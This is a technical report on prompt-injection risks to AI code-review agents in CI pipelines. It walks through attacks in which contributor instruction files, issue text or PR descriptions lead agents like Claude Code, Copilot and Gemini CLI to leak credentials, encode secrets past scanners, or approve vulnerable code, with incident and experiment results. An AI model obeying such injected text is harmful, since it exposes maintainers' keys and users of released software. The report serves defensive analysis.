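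The model may have some evidence of where the instruction file came from. If the contributor added it in this pull request, the file appears in the diff, and a careful model could notice that the change contains instructions for its own review. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 may have noticed this, or they may just have found the requests suspicious. One could test this by putting the same restriction in the maintainers' file on the base branch. A model that followed the restriction there but refused it in the pull request would be taking its origin into account. A model that refused it in both places would be safer against this attack but less useful to the maintainers.

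A harness can compare the instruction file with the copy on the base branch using an ordinary program, which gives the same answer every time and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. If the harness never loads the contributor's version as guidance, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both start from the maintainers' instructions. The contributor could still put the request in the description or a code comment, but could no longer deliver it through the instruction file, where the older models failed.

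Loading instruction files from the base branch keeps the maintainers' guidance in force and withholds trust only from text they haven't accepted yet. The main loss is that nobody can try out new instructions in the pull request that proposes them. Isbarov and colleagues object that these files are useful because they are trusted, so removing the trust removes the feature. That is true if the harness stops trusting instruction files altogether, but loading them from the base branch doesn't require that.

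### GitLab and Hugging Face

To see whether the problem was specific to GitHub, the team tried two of the attacks on GitLab, another code-hosting site, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, with Claude Code as the reviewer on both. The team wrote these workflows itself and made sure that the attacker's CLAUDE.md file was in the folder when the review started.

Isbarov and colleagues conclude that the attacks carried over to these two workflows. This is expected, since the harness looks for the file on disk regardless of which site it came from. But for one input channel, GitHub and GitLab gave the same result and Hugging Face gave a different one, so platform details can also matter.

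This evidence is much thinner than the GitHub results. It covers one agent and none of the sites' own products, such as GitLab's AI assistant, GitLab Duo. A team on another platform should take it as a reason to test its own reviewer.

### How far the results reach

The team took its workflows from the vendors' published examples but changed the trigger in Google's. Google's example starts on an ordinary pull request event, so a run for a fork gets no stored secrets. The team's trigger makes the secrets available, an option Google documents with a security warning. The theft of the Gemini key therefore applies to projects that have made the same choice. The other GitHub workflows kept their published configuration.

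The results also describe a job that reviews outside contributions automatically, which it does only because the library's maintainers turned off the write-access rule in Anthropic's action. Other projects may have left that rule on.

The failed attacks in the study don't rule out others that would succeed. Isbarov and colleagues don't claim to have tried every way of misleading a reviewer, and an attacker who knew that a project used Opus 4.7 could look for one that works on that model. Five runs are also too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that works one time in ten would fail all five runs more often than not, and a contributor can try more than five times.

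The individual results will go out of date as vendors change their models and harnesses. The team expects this and says it is why they reported the flaws to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing the attacks.

### What vendors have changed

Anthropic has moved some of its action's settings to the base branch. Adversa AI demonstrated that the action approved every MCP server named in the pull request's own settings. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, covers this mechanism in *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026).

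Version 1.0.74 of the action fixes the flaw by restoring the MCP file and the project's folder of Claude settings from the base branch before Claude Code starts, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751* (2026). Projects that follow a moving version label received the fix automatically, while those that had pinned an older version had to update it themselves. Pinning would have kept out the hostile jqwik release, but it also kept out this fix, so somebody has to read the security notices for whatever the library pins.

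The fix is a good model for instruction files because the harness replaces the contributor's copy before anything can act on it. But the entry mentions only the MCP file and the settings folder, so the maintainers should separately test how the action now treats a CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder.

GitHub, by contrast, now has Copilot's reviewer read instruction files from the head branch. The reviewer began reading an AGENTS.md file from the repository's main folder in June 2026, as GitHub's *Copilot code review AGENTS.md support and UI improvements* (2026) announced. GitHub switched to the head branch a month later, in a release that also added REVIEW.md, GEMINI.md and CLAUDE.md to the files Copilot reads. A CLAUDE.md file that a project wrote for a different tool now guides Copilot's reviews as well.

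Reading the instruction file from the head branch is convenient for a company whose employees all have write access. It probably adds little risk there, because the company already has some trust in anyone who can propose new instructions. It is a poor default for a public software library, because when Copilot reviews a pull request from a fork, the contributor's version of the file shapes the review of their own code. GitHub could keep most of the convenience by using the head branch when the author has write access and the base branch for everyone else.

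Some of Copilot's limits reduce the harm. GitHub says Copilot doesn't support instructions to block a merge or follow an outside link, so an attacker can't count on the file to make Copilot fetch more guidance from a web page. The July release also put reviews behind a firewall by default, except on machines that the owner provides. The firewall can make it harder to send out a stolen secret, but it doesn't prevent Copilot from leaving out a warning.

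### What loading from the base branch leaves open

The base branch can still contain unsafe instructions if the maintainers have merged them. A contributor could add a harmless-looking instruction in one pull request and use it to influence the review of the next. The maintainers should treat any change to an instruction file as a change to the reviewer's configuration, even when the same pull request also corrects documentation.

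Text can also get into the file without a pull request changing it. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, found a Codex vulnerability in which a malicious dependency could write to AGENTS.md. If the library's job restores the maintainers' file before installing the 40 dependencies, one of those packages could replace the file before the agent reads it at startup. The job should restore the instruction files immediately before the agent starts.

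Maintainers also have to decide which files to restore. During their study, Isbarov and colleagues saw the set of trusted files grow from plain instruction files to include stored commands in another format and custom tools written as programs. They did not test the newer kinds as attack channels. Still, the vendor decides what its harness loads, so a list the maintainers draw up today may be incomplete after the next update.

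The library's maintainers can check their own job with a harmless test. One of them opens a pull request from an account without write access, adding an instruction file that tells the reviewer to end its comment with a particular word. If the word appears, an outsider's file can guide the review. If it doesn't, the model may have loaded the instruction without following it, so they should also check which files the harness loaded. For Codex, OpenAI recommends checking its log to see which instruction files it used.

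## Credentials, write access and output channels within the tool's reach

Even if the library's review job loads only the maintainers' own instruction file, the model still reads the contributor's description and code, which may mislead it. The resulting harm depends on what the job has access to at that moment. The maintainers therefore need a second inventory of the job's secrets, tokens, tools and network routes, and of every place where its output appears.

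### The privilege inventory

The workflow file names the stored secrets the job receives, the permissions of its token and most of the tools the model may use, but the runner may hold other credentials and the vendor's component may add its own tools. The maintainers can fill these gaps during a harmless run by listing the names (never the values) of the environment variables and checking which outside addresses the runner can contact.

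An inventory for a job like theirs could contain the following entries. A shell is a tool that runs any command, and a cache holds files that jobs keep between runs to save time.

| What the job holds | What an attacker could do with it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Key to the model provider | Make paid calls at the maintainers' expense | Until a maintainer revokes it |
| The job's token | Anything the workflow permits in this repository | Until the job ends |
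| Publishing key | Release a version under the library's name | Until a maintainer revokes it |
| File-reading tool | See any file the harness doesn't block, including system files that contain credentials | During the run |
| Shell | Run any program on the runner | During the run, or longer on a machine the owner provides |
| Network access | Send data out or fetch more instructions | During the run |
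| Shared cache | Change files that another job will load | Until the entry expires or someone deletes it |
| Comments, commits, logs and run summaries | Publish whatever the model has read | Until someone deletes them, and copies may remain |

Attackers can work out much of this table by reading the workflow files in a public repository, and Microsoft points out that they can use those files to choose an output channel. About one in five of the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo found named the targeted agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had evidently studied the workflow first.

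The secrets the model can reach are harder to identify. Anthropic's action removes credentials from the environment of shell commands when outsiders can trigger the job. Microsoft found that this protection didn't cover the file-reading tool, which ran in the main process and could still reach the model key there. In a laboratory test, hostile text led Claude to read the key and output it in a slightly altered form, so GitHub's scanner, which blanks out recognisable keys, missed it. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and six days later Anthropic blocked the tool from opening the system files involved.

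Other researchers found similar gaps in GitHub's Copilot agent and Google's Gemini CLI. In both, an attacker could get credentials from the parent process, the program that started the model's commands. Because three vendors had this problem, an operator should assume the model can reach any secret on the runner.

### The two pull request triggers

Two GitHub events can start a job when someone opens or updates a pull request, and they give the job very different levels of access.

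When a change from a fork triggers a job through `pull_request`, the job gets a read-only token and no stored secrets. Even if the contributor's code takes over the runner, there is little to steal.

With `pull_request_target`, the job runs on behalf of the repository that would receive the change. It uses the owner's version of the workflow file, so the contributor can't rewrite the job. It can also use stored secrets and a token with write permissions, even when the change comes from a fork. This suits tasks such as adding labels, which don't need the contributor's code.

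An automatic AI reviewer needs an API key for the model and permission to post its comment. A `pull_request` job for a fork has neither, so an owner who wants every outside contribution reviewed automatically has a strong reason to choose `pull_request_target`. The library's maintainers chose it for their review job.

The risk is greatest when such a job also checks out the contributor's code, because the code and the secrets are then on the same machine. A March notice on the security site Openwall (2026), published during an active attack, recommends that projects use `pull_request` where possible and warns against checking out code from forks in privileged jobs.

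An AI reviewer could follow the second recommendation by fetching the diff as text. This would stop the contributor's files from running or from loading as settings, but the model would still read the contributor's words.

The restriction on forks also doesn't apply to jobs that start when someone opens an issue or posts a comment. An issue doesn't come from a fork, so the job can use the repository's secrets no matter who opened the issue. In several of the cases below, the attack came through an issue.

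### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack method that worked against three vendors' agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University with assisting him. Guan named the method after the "command and control" servers that criminals use to direct hacked computers, but it needs no such server because GitHub carries both the hostile text and the stolen credentials.

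| Agent | Input channel | What the agent could use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | A shell, the model key and the job's token | Both credentials appeared as "findings" in a comment |
| Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | The model key | The key appeared in a public comment |
| Copilot agent | Hidden text in an issue that a user assigned to it | Four credentials and permission to push code | The credentials left in an ordinary push to GitHub |

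These were demonstrations, and the first applies more narrowly than the table suggests. GitHub restricts forks by default, as *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* also mentions. That restriction would stop an outsider from using the first attack against a project that kept the default trigger, but it would not stop one from using it against the library.

GitHub had protected its Copilot agent by filtering its environment variables, scanning its output for secrets and placing it behind a network firewall. Techzine reports that Guan got past all three because the parent process still had the credentials, encoding them hid them from the scanner, and the firewall allowed the agent to push them to GitHub. A coding agent has to send code to GitHub, so a firewall can't block that channel without stopping the agent's work.

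The vendors' responses did little to warn users. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that Anthropic received the finding in October 2025, rated its severity 9.4 out of 10, paid $100 and revised the security notes in its documentation. GitHub first dismissed the Copilot report as a known issue and later paid $500. Google paid $1,337, according to Techzine. None of the three published an advisory or registered the flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue, so a project that pinned an old version might never learn that it was exposed. GitHub's March 2026 plans for its workflows include more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

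### Novee Security's findings

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the vendors' own repositories. He used the vendors' default configurations, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). These tests were also demonstrations, but they used real workflows.

According to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*, hidden text in an issue could make Claude Code execute an attacker's code on the runner, which exposed tokens and could allow changes to the repository. After a fix, Meged got data out by encoding it in requests to a repository he controlled on Hugging Face. A list of permitted sites gives weak protection if anyone can open an account on one of them. Eventually, he could recover secrets with no connection to an attacker's server, no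 writes and no logs. Anthropic patched each flaw and paid for the reports.

Meged ran the Gemini CLI with the settings that Google's documentation recommends for jobs that process untrusted input. The harness didn't enforce one of the operator's restrictions when running a command, and an attacker could read credentials from the parent process. Google's advisory rates this vulnerability 10.0, the maximum severity. Maintainers who copied the restriction from a workflow file into their inventory would have recorded a limit that the harness didn't enforce, so they need to test limits as well as list them.

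The Codex finding involved a workflow that looks for duplicate issues, in which two agents ran one after the other in a shared folder. An attacker could get the first agent to create a file that the second loaded as trusted guidance. OpenAI's sandbox protected a list of known locations, but the list was incomplete. If a later agent has more permissions than an earlier one, an attacker can use text that the earlier agent reads to direct the later one.

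Meged concludes that prompt injection was "just the delivery mechanism" and that the actual flaws lay in how the harness made and combined decisions. A harness might approve a command because it looks safe, then publish the output by default, and the combination leaks a secret. His results and the Copilot case support this. But the model must also request the command, so the outcome depends on both the model and the harness, as it did with instruction files.

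The vendors have issued fixes, according to SC Media, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

### The Cline release

The best-documented real incident began with a job that sorted issues for Cline, an AI coding agent. Cline published its own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), a week after an unauthorised release of its command-line package. According to that account, the project added the job on 21 December 2025 using Anthropic's action. Any GitHub user could trigger the job by opening an issue, and the job gave Claude a shell.

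The job could read the code and write to issues, but it could not change the code or publish anything. However, it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which held the publishing credentials. An attacker who got Claude to run a command could have replaced files in that cache. The release job would then have loaded those files and run the attacker's code with access to the credentials.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing until he published it on 9 February, then removed the job within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. Cline deleted the wrong token for the npm package registry, but the management page showed no active tokens, so the team believed the work was complete.

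On 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline CLI. The release also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on users' machines without their consent. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

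Accounts differ on how serious this was. sisaku-security describes a compromised repository and a malicious package. Rizwan says that nobody compromised the source code and that the release contained no malicious code, based on a file-by-file comparison that found one changed file. Still, nothing in Cline's design limited what the attacker could ship, so the outcome was mild because the attacker chose to do little harm.

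The post-mortem explains how an attacker could have reached the token through the issue job, but not how this attacker obtained it. The unauthorised release is certain, and prompt injection is the likely first step, though Rizwan does not show that it was.

Cline removed its AI issue jobs. Rizwan compares a shell in such a job to "giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline also stopped using the cache in any job that handles publishing credentials. Its release job now proves its identity to npm on each run, so there is no long-lived token to steal. The team also tests whether an old credential has stopped working, which would have caught the mistake of 9 February.

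### Other attacks in the wild

Public evidence of attacks is growing, but much of it is of attempts. In June 2026, Microsoft reported seeing prompt injection in public repositories that used AI workflows from several vendors. In one case, the injection was disguised as an issue requesting a diagnostic feature. The project's agent, which could search and read files and open pull requests, proposed a documentation change containing hidden code. If merged, the change would have stolen login sessions from visitors to the documentation site.

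The agent did what the attacker wanted, but in a fork of a large documentation project. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test what worked. The incident is therefore evidence of preparation, with no known victim.

Nakibly and Babo describe an issue opened in Google's own Gemini CLI repository in July 2026. It looked like an ordinary bug report but contained hidden instructions for the agent that finds duplicates to copy the job's token to a place from which a later step might publish it. Credential theft was the most common aim of the 43 attacks, at 44%, according to Head Topics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」*, a Japanese news summary of the study.

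To estimate whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 offline against five models. One small, fast model tried to carry out eight, and the other four models never complied. A project might well choose a small model to sort many issues cheaply. The test shows how the models responded to these texts, but not what happened in the original repositories, where the harness and permissions also mattered.

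A larger campaign involved no AI model. The Register reported on 29 October 2026 that Radware, the security company where Nakibly and Babo work, had found at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments with hidden commands, aimed at 61 public repositories. According to Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, most of these posts appeared within 43 minutes on 1 September. The commands worked only where a workflow pasted the text into a shell command, the same kind of mistake as Roo Code's. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases but could not tell whether they changed any code.

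The attacker used the same public channels that supply an AI reviewer's input, though those 83 posts were not prompt injections.

Datadog describes another campaign, which reached one of its own repositories. Between 27 February and 2 March 2026, one account opened 16 pull requests and two issues and posted eight comments across nine repositories. The account claimed to be an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. If the claim is true, attackers may now be able to search for weak workflows with little effort, and a small library can't rely on obscurity for protection.

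The confirmed harm in these cases is small compared with what the demonstrations achieved. The actual harm could be greater, since an attacker who copies a key from a comment and then deletes the comment leaves little evidence for outsiders to find.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two tests help operators spot dangerous combinations in a privilege inventory. The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data, and removing any one of them should prevent the theft.

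In GitLost, a demonstration by Noma Security, an AI agent had credentials, write access and an output channel. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) describes how the agent, running in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, could read every repository in an organisation, including private ones. Hidden instructions in a public issue led it to post confidential data as a public comment. The attacker needed no credentials, and Cross reports no confirmed use of the flaw outside the demonstration.

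Meta's Rule of Two is broader than Willison's test, which concerns theft, because it also covers an agent that uses its access to alter code or settings. In Microsoft's version of the rule, an AI workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or secrets, and the ability to change something or communicate externally.

A dangerous tool can pass both tests. The agent in Microsoft's documentation example needed no private data or stolen secret to propose hostile code. It had untrusted input and permission to open pull requests, which are only two of Meta's three properties. An agent that can edit issues has the same two properties and can rewrite the text that a more powerful job reads.

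Assessing workflows one at a time can also make them look safer than they are. Cline's issue job had no direct access to the publishing credentials, but it was dangerous because it shared a cache with the release job. The maintainers should therefore treat jobs that share a cache, a folder or an editable issue as one system, and assess their combined credentials and permissions.

It can also be hard to establish that one of the three is missing. The model key on the runner is private data, but the maintainers might overlook it because the library's code is public. The comments the job posts can carry data out, which the maintainers might miss if they have blocked outside websites. Meged's last result shows that even an operator who watches connections, writes and logs may overlook a channel.

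Almost every automatic reviewer of outside contributions fails a literal reading of the Rule of Two, because it reads strangers' text, its harness holds a model key, and it posts a comment. A harness that reliably keeps the key away from the model might pass, but three vendors have had trouble building one. The rule also doesn't distinguish a leaked model key, which costs the maintainers money, from a leaked publishing key, which endangers everyone who installs the library. To compare designs that fail the rule, the maintainers have to work out the worst result of each.

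### Three set-ups for the library

Suppose the review job can only read files and post a comment. It has no shell, and its token can read the public code and write to pull requests. The worst likely outcome is that the model key appears in a public comment and a stranger runs up charges until the maintainers revoke it. If the harness keeps the key out of reach, the contributor can still make the job post a misleading comment in the project's name, and the hosted app may then read that comment.

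This set-up becomes much more dangerous if the maintainers replace the job's standard token with one that covers all their repositories, perhaps so that the reviewer can consult related projects. If one of those repositories is private and used to prepare security fixes, a hostile pull request could make the job publish a flaw before users have a fix, much as in GitLost. The standard token prevents this because it is limited to one repository.

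In the second set-up, the job also has a shell so the reviewer can run the tests. The contributor may not have to mislead the model, because the tests can include the contributor's own code. The maintainers should assume any outside contributor can run any program on the runner and take whatever credentials it holds.

The worst outcome is a malicious release of the library. This could happen even though the review job has no publishing key, if that job can write to a cache that the release job later loads, as in Cline's case. The two jobs are more likely to share a cache when `pull_request_target` triggers the review, because the review job then normally runs in the context of the base branch. If the jobs share no cache or other link, the damage should be limited to the runner, its credentials and whatever the token can change. A GitHub-supplied runner disappears after the job, but an intruder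 may remain on a machine that the maintainers provide.

In the third set-up, the job can change the repository and has the publishing key. The maintainers might want this so the reviewer can fix small mistakes and release the corrections without waiting for them. A hostile pull request could then lead to a release under the library's name before any maintainer has seen it. Projects that update automatically would install it, and the bank could end up running it in its payment service. The provenance record would be correct, as with jqwik.

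Write access can make the damage last. Isbarov and colleagues say a successful attack could hide code in the build configuration. The maintainers' next legitimate release could then include that code even if they had revoked the publishing key. They would have to check every commit and release since the attack, as Cline did for a period of eight weeks, and warn users who had already installed a bad version.

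The tool can review the date fix without write access to the code or the publishing key. If the maintainers keep both out of the job, each release takes them a few more minutes.

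## How far a review verdict can be relied on

A review job that can only read files and post a comment can still harm the library if the maintainers believe a wrong comment. Suppose the date fix contains a flaw that lets a malformed date crash any website that uses the library. The reviewer posts a comment that the change is correct, a maintainer merges it, and the flaw goes out with the next release, even though nobody has stolen a key or exceeded a permission. The reviewer can also object to correct code, and a maintainer then loses time finding out that the objection is wrong.

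### The contributor's description

The description is often the only place where a contributor explains why a change exists. The code shows that the date fix rounds seconds differently, but not that users had asked for it. Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli (2026) surveyed developers for *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* and found that 60% considered descriptions very or extremely important. The developers most consistently valued the purpose of the change, the reason for it and links to related issues. But only 55% of descriptions stated a purpose in a sample of about 80,000 pull requests from 156 GitHub projects.

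The contributor who describes a change also wants it merged, so the description comes from an interested party. It can be wrong because the contributor has misunderstood their own code, or because they are dishonest and have described a harmful change as useful. Pirouzkhah and colleagues found that pull requests whose authors asked for a particular kind of feedback had 64% to 72% higher odds of being merged, depending on the statistical model. This doesn't show that the wording persuaded anyone, because careful authors may be more likely to make such requests and may also write better code.

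A contributor's description is the best source on what a change is meant to do, but a reviewer should use the code, not the description, to judge whether the change is safe. AI reviewers don't always do so, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, looked at why review agents missed bugs in real pull requests and found cases where an agent had trusted a misleading description or code comment.

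### The framing experiment

People often judge the same facts differently depending on how someone presents them, which psychologists call the framing effect. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do this when they look for security flaws.

The team took 250 pairs of files from open-source projects, each containing a file with a known vulnerability and the same file after developers had fixed it. Three vulnerable files had no usable content, which left 497. More than half of the fixes changed five lines or fewer, so a model could not tell the two versions apart by their general quality.

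Six models reviewed every file under five wordings of the request, for 14,910 queries in total. One wording was neutral, two warned of a flaw, and two assured the model that the code was safe. The warnings and assurances each came in a mild and a firm version, and the firm warning stated the type of flaw. The table compares the neutral wording with the firm assurance. Flags on patched files count as false because the known flaw was gone.

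| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Patched files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, told safe | Patched files flagged, told safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97.2% | 96.8% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 92.8% | 79.4% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 95.2% | 53.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 75.5% | 54.9% |
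| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 71.2% |

A detection rate of 97% does not by itself show that a reviewer can tell vulnerable files from patched ones, because a program that flagged every file without reading it would score 100%. GPT-4o mini came close to flagging every file under neutral wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged vulnerable and patched files at the same rate, so its flags could not be used to tell which files still had the known flaw.

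Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the six models under neutral wording, but it flagged 95.7% of the vulnerable files and 88.0% of the patched ones, a gap of only 7.7 percentage points. When the request said the code was safe, the rate fell to 88.8% for vulnerable files and fell further for patched ones, to 71.2%, which widened the gap to 17.6 points. The gap also widened for the other five models, though by only about one point for GPT-4o mini.

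By this measure, the assurance made the models less likely to raise an alarm but no worse at distinguishing the two versions. Raising fewer alarms can still hurt a project. Opus 4.5 passed about 11 of the 247 vulnerable files under neutral wording and about 28 when told that the code was safe. A flaw in a released library usually does more harm than a false alarm, so the maintainers might prefer the reviewer that flags too much. The increase in missed files could be chance, however, since the change for Opus 4.5 was statistically clear only on patched files.

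About half the files in the experiment were vulnerable. Based on the same rates, 52% of the files Opus 4.5 flagged were vulnerable under neutral wording and 55% under the assurance, so a flag added very little information. Among the files it passed, a little over a quarter were vulnerable in both conditions, so a clean verdict was some evidence of safety, but far from enough to merge on. These shares would be different in ordinary development, where vulnerable files are much rarer.

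The mild assurance changed the detection rates of the two Claude 4.5 models by less than four points, but it lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 68.4% to 14.6%. Warnings that the code contained a flaw made little difference to most models, which were already flagging nearly everything.

In this experiment, the assurance was part of the request, where an operator's own words would normally go. A contributor would put it in the description instead, and Isbarov and colleagues found that models can respond very differently to the same words there. The models in this experiment also received a whole file, typically about 700 lines, without the diff that shows a reviewer which lines changed. The rates therefore don't predict how a review job would perform on the date fix.

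### The reasons behind the flags

A model can flag a vulnerable file for the wrong reason. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked the models' explanations and found that, under neutral wording, Opus 4.5 identified the actual vulnerability in 54.0% of the vulnerable files it flagged, and Sonnet 4.5 in 42.4%. Most of the other models' flags on vulnerable files were also for something other than the actual vulnerability.

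Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the right reason for a larger share of their flags when told that the code was safe (61.5% and 58.5%). Multiplying the share of correct reasons by the detection rate suggests that Opus 4.5 found the real flaw in about 52% of the vulnerable files under neutral wording and about 55% under the assurance, and Sonnet 4.5 in about 41% and 44%. So for these two models, most of the flags that disappeared under the assurance had given the wrong reason. This conclusion does not extend to GPT-4o mini, which correctly identified only eight of the 247 vulnerabilities under the assurance.

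Some of the flags counted as false alarms pointed to real defects. "Patched" means only that developers had fixed one known vulnerability, and a file can contain others. Of the 240 flags the team examined on patched files, 25% pointed to real defects that developers later fixed. For Opus 4.5 the share was 57.5%. If its sample of 40 flags is representative, the model's true false alarm rate on patched files was closer to 37% than to the measured 88%. The models may have seen some of those later fixes in training, so this doesn't prove that they found the defects on their own.

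The remaining flags were wrong, usually because the model had overlooked a safety check in the code or made a false claim about how the code behaves. For instance, Opus 4.5 misread the order in which C performs two operations and reported an overflow in the image program ImageMagick that could not occur. A maintainer would need some knowledge of C to reject that finding.

### Newer models

Four of the six models were already old when the study appeared, and Anthropic has since replaced the two Claude 4.5 models. Newer models still seem to flag too much, though perhaps less than the older ones. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports false positive rates between 15% and 46% for general models on a test with single functions. In that test, Opus 4.7 flagged 64.7% of all samples and Sonnet 4.6 flagged 68.7%. The paper promotes a specialised security model that does better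 on the same test, so its choice of test deserves some caution. Its figures also come from different code, so they can't be compared directly with the 88.0% for Opus 4.5.

A stricter scoring method gives a model credit only when it flags the vulnerable version of a piece of code and passes the patched one, so a model that flags everything scores zero. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), earlier work with this method found that language models, including large general ones, rarely judged both versions correctly.

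Yang and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, report more favourable results. They collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source repositories, each containing a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. They gave agents the code, title and description, but did not tell them that there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug in its five highest-ranked comments in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier.

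Human reviewers had missed some of these bugs, which were discovered only after the merge. Opus 5 found 64.2% of them, which is a strong argument for using an AI reviewer. But every pull request in the test contained a bug, so the result doesn't show how often the agent objects to correct code. The limit of five comments at least prevents an agent from scoring well by listing every possible problem.

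The best agent missed more than a quarter of the bugs, although nobody had tried to hide them. Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs they could find only by understanding distant parts of the code. Their performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 pull requests from private company repositories. A reviewer that works well on the public library may therefore do worse on the bank's payment service.

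### Hiding the contributor's text

Alexopoulos and colleagues then tested Claude Code and CodeRabbit on 33 changes that would each reintroduce a known vulnerability into a real project. When the accompanying text only named the changed files, Claude Code rejected 16 of its 17 changes and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of its 16. This is much better than the results on whole files would suggest, but the test included no legitimate changes, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have received a perfect score.

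Persistent adversaries who controlled the accompanying text eventually got 32 of the 33 changes accepted. The team then hid that text from the reviewer and repeated the reviews. Hiding the description alone restored detection in 16 of the 32 cases. Also hiding the commit messages and code comments restored it in 12 of the remaining 16.

The last four changes had also passed with the plain text, so persuasion was not the cause. One affected only a configuration that the project advises against. The other three passed because of a fault in CodeRabbit's system, which the researchers reported to the company. When the researchers simulated a fix, CodeRabbit rejected all three.

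Hiding the description was enough in 12 of 17 cases for Claude Code, but in only 4 of 15 for CodeRabbit, where comments and commit messages mattered more. Hiding only the description may therefore help little. The harness must also stop the model from using its tools to fetch the hidden text, for instance from the commit history.

Hiding text from a model can make its reviews worse, and Alexopoulos and colleagues did not measure this effect on honest changes. *CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) argues that a model without the description and the linked issue cannot grasp the intent behind a change, so its review is superficial. *ALIBI* (2026) rejects removing all code comments as a defence, because earlier work found that comments help models detect vulnerabilities.

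In *LAURA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) roughly measure how much context helps an AI reviewer. They built a review system on two models and had experienced developers compare its comments on 384 changes with those of the original human reviewers. With full context, 20.0% of the comments fully matched the human ones with GPT-4o and 18.5% with DeepSeek v3. Without the extra context, the shares fell to 17.7% and 16.4%, a loss of about one fully matching comment in nine. The team removed the title, description, commit message, file path and surrounding code together, so the description alone probably accounts for less of the loss. Both models are also old, and a newer one may make better use of the description.

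A reviewer that can't see the description also loses a way to catch a dishonest contributor. If someone describes a change as a documentation fix but it alters how the library checks its input, the mismatch is a warning sign.

The maintainers could keep most of both benefits by running two reviews. The first would judge the security of the change without the contributor's text, and the second would read the description and check whether the code does what it claims. If the second review omitted a concern raised by the first, a maintainer would check it themselves. Running both reviews roughly doubles the model fees, and it only helps if somebody reads the disagreements.

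### Three uses of a verdict

The damage from a wrong verdict depends on what the project does with it. The project can treat the verdict as advice to a maintainer, require a passing result before a merge, or count the verdict as one of the approvals a merge needs.

| Use | If the reviewer wrongly passes a change | If the reviewer wrongly objects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to a person | The maintainer may read the change less carefully | The maintainer loses time |
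| Required check | One obstacle disappears, but the others remain | Nobody can merge until the check passes or someone overrides it |
| Counted approval | The change gains an approval that a person would otherwise have to give | A person can still approve the change |

Since September 2025, repository owners have been able to run Copilot's reviewer automatically without adding any condition for merging, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025). The maintainer then decides whether to merge, but its advice may still influence how they read the code.

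*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 professional developers reviewed code alone or with a prepared review that came from ChatGPT or looked as if it did. Developers who had the prepared review concentrated on the places it mentioned and may have overlooked others. They did not save time, because they had to check the comments, and they were no more confident in their conclusions. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since then, so a prepared review might now save time. The effect on attention is more likely to persist, because people have more reason to look where a better reviewer points.

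People also tend to trust fluent explanations. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that developers may scrutinize well-written AI output less than they would a colleague's code. It recommends prompting developers to justify their decision before they accept a suggestion, which has reduced overreliance on AI in earlier studies. The library's maintainers could similarly read the diff and note their own opinion before opening the AI review.

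Two favourable AI reviews shouldn't count as two independent opinions. The library's review job and its hosted app both read the contributor's description, so one misleading claim there could affect both reviews.

**Required checks.** A check is a pass or fail result that a program attaches to a pull request. The program can't block a merge unless the repository makes the check required. Vercel's *code approvers* describes such a setup, in which an app that doesn't use a language model fails a required check until the right people have approved the change.

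A required AI check is fairly safe if the project adds it to human approval and changes nothing else. If the AI is misled into passing a bad change, that change still needs the same human approval as before. The danger is that maintainers see the green mark and treat their own approval as a formality.

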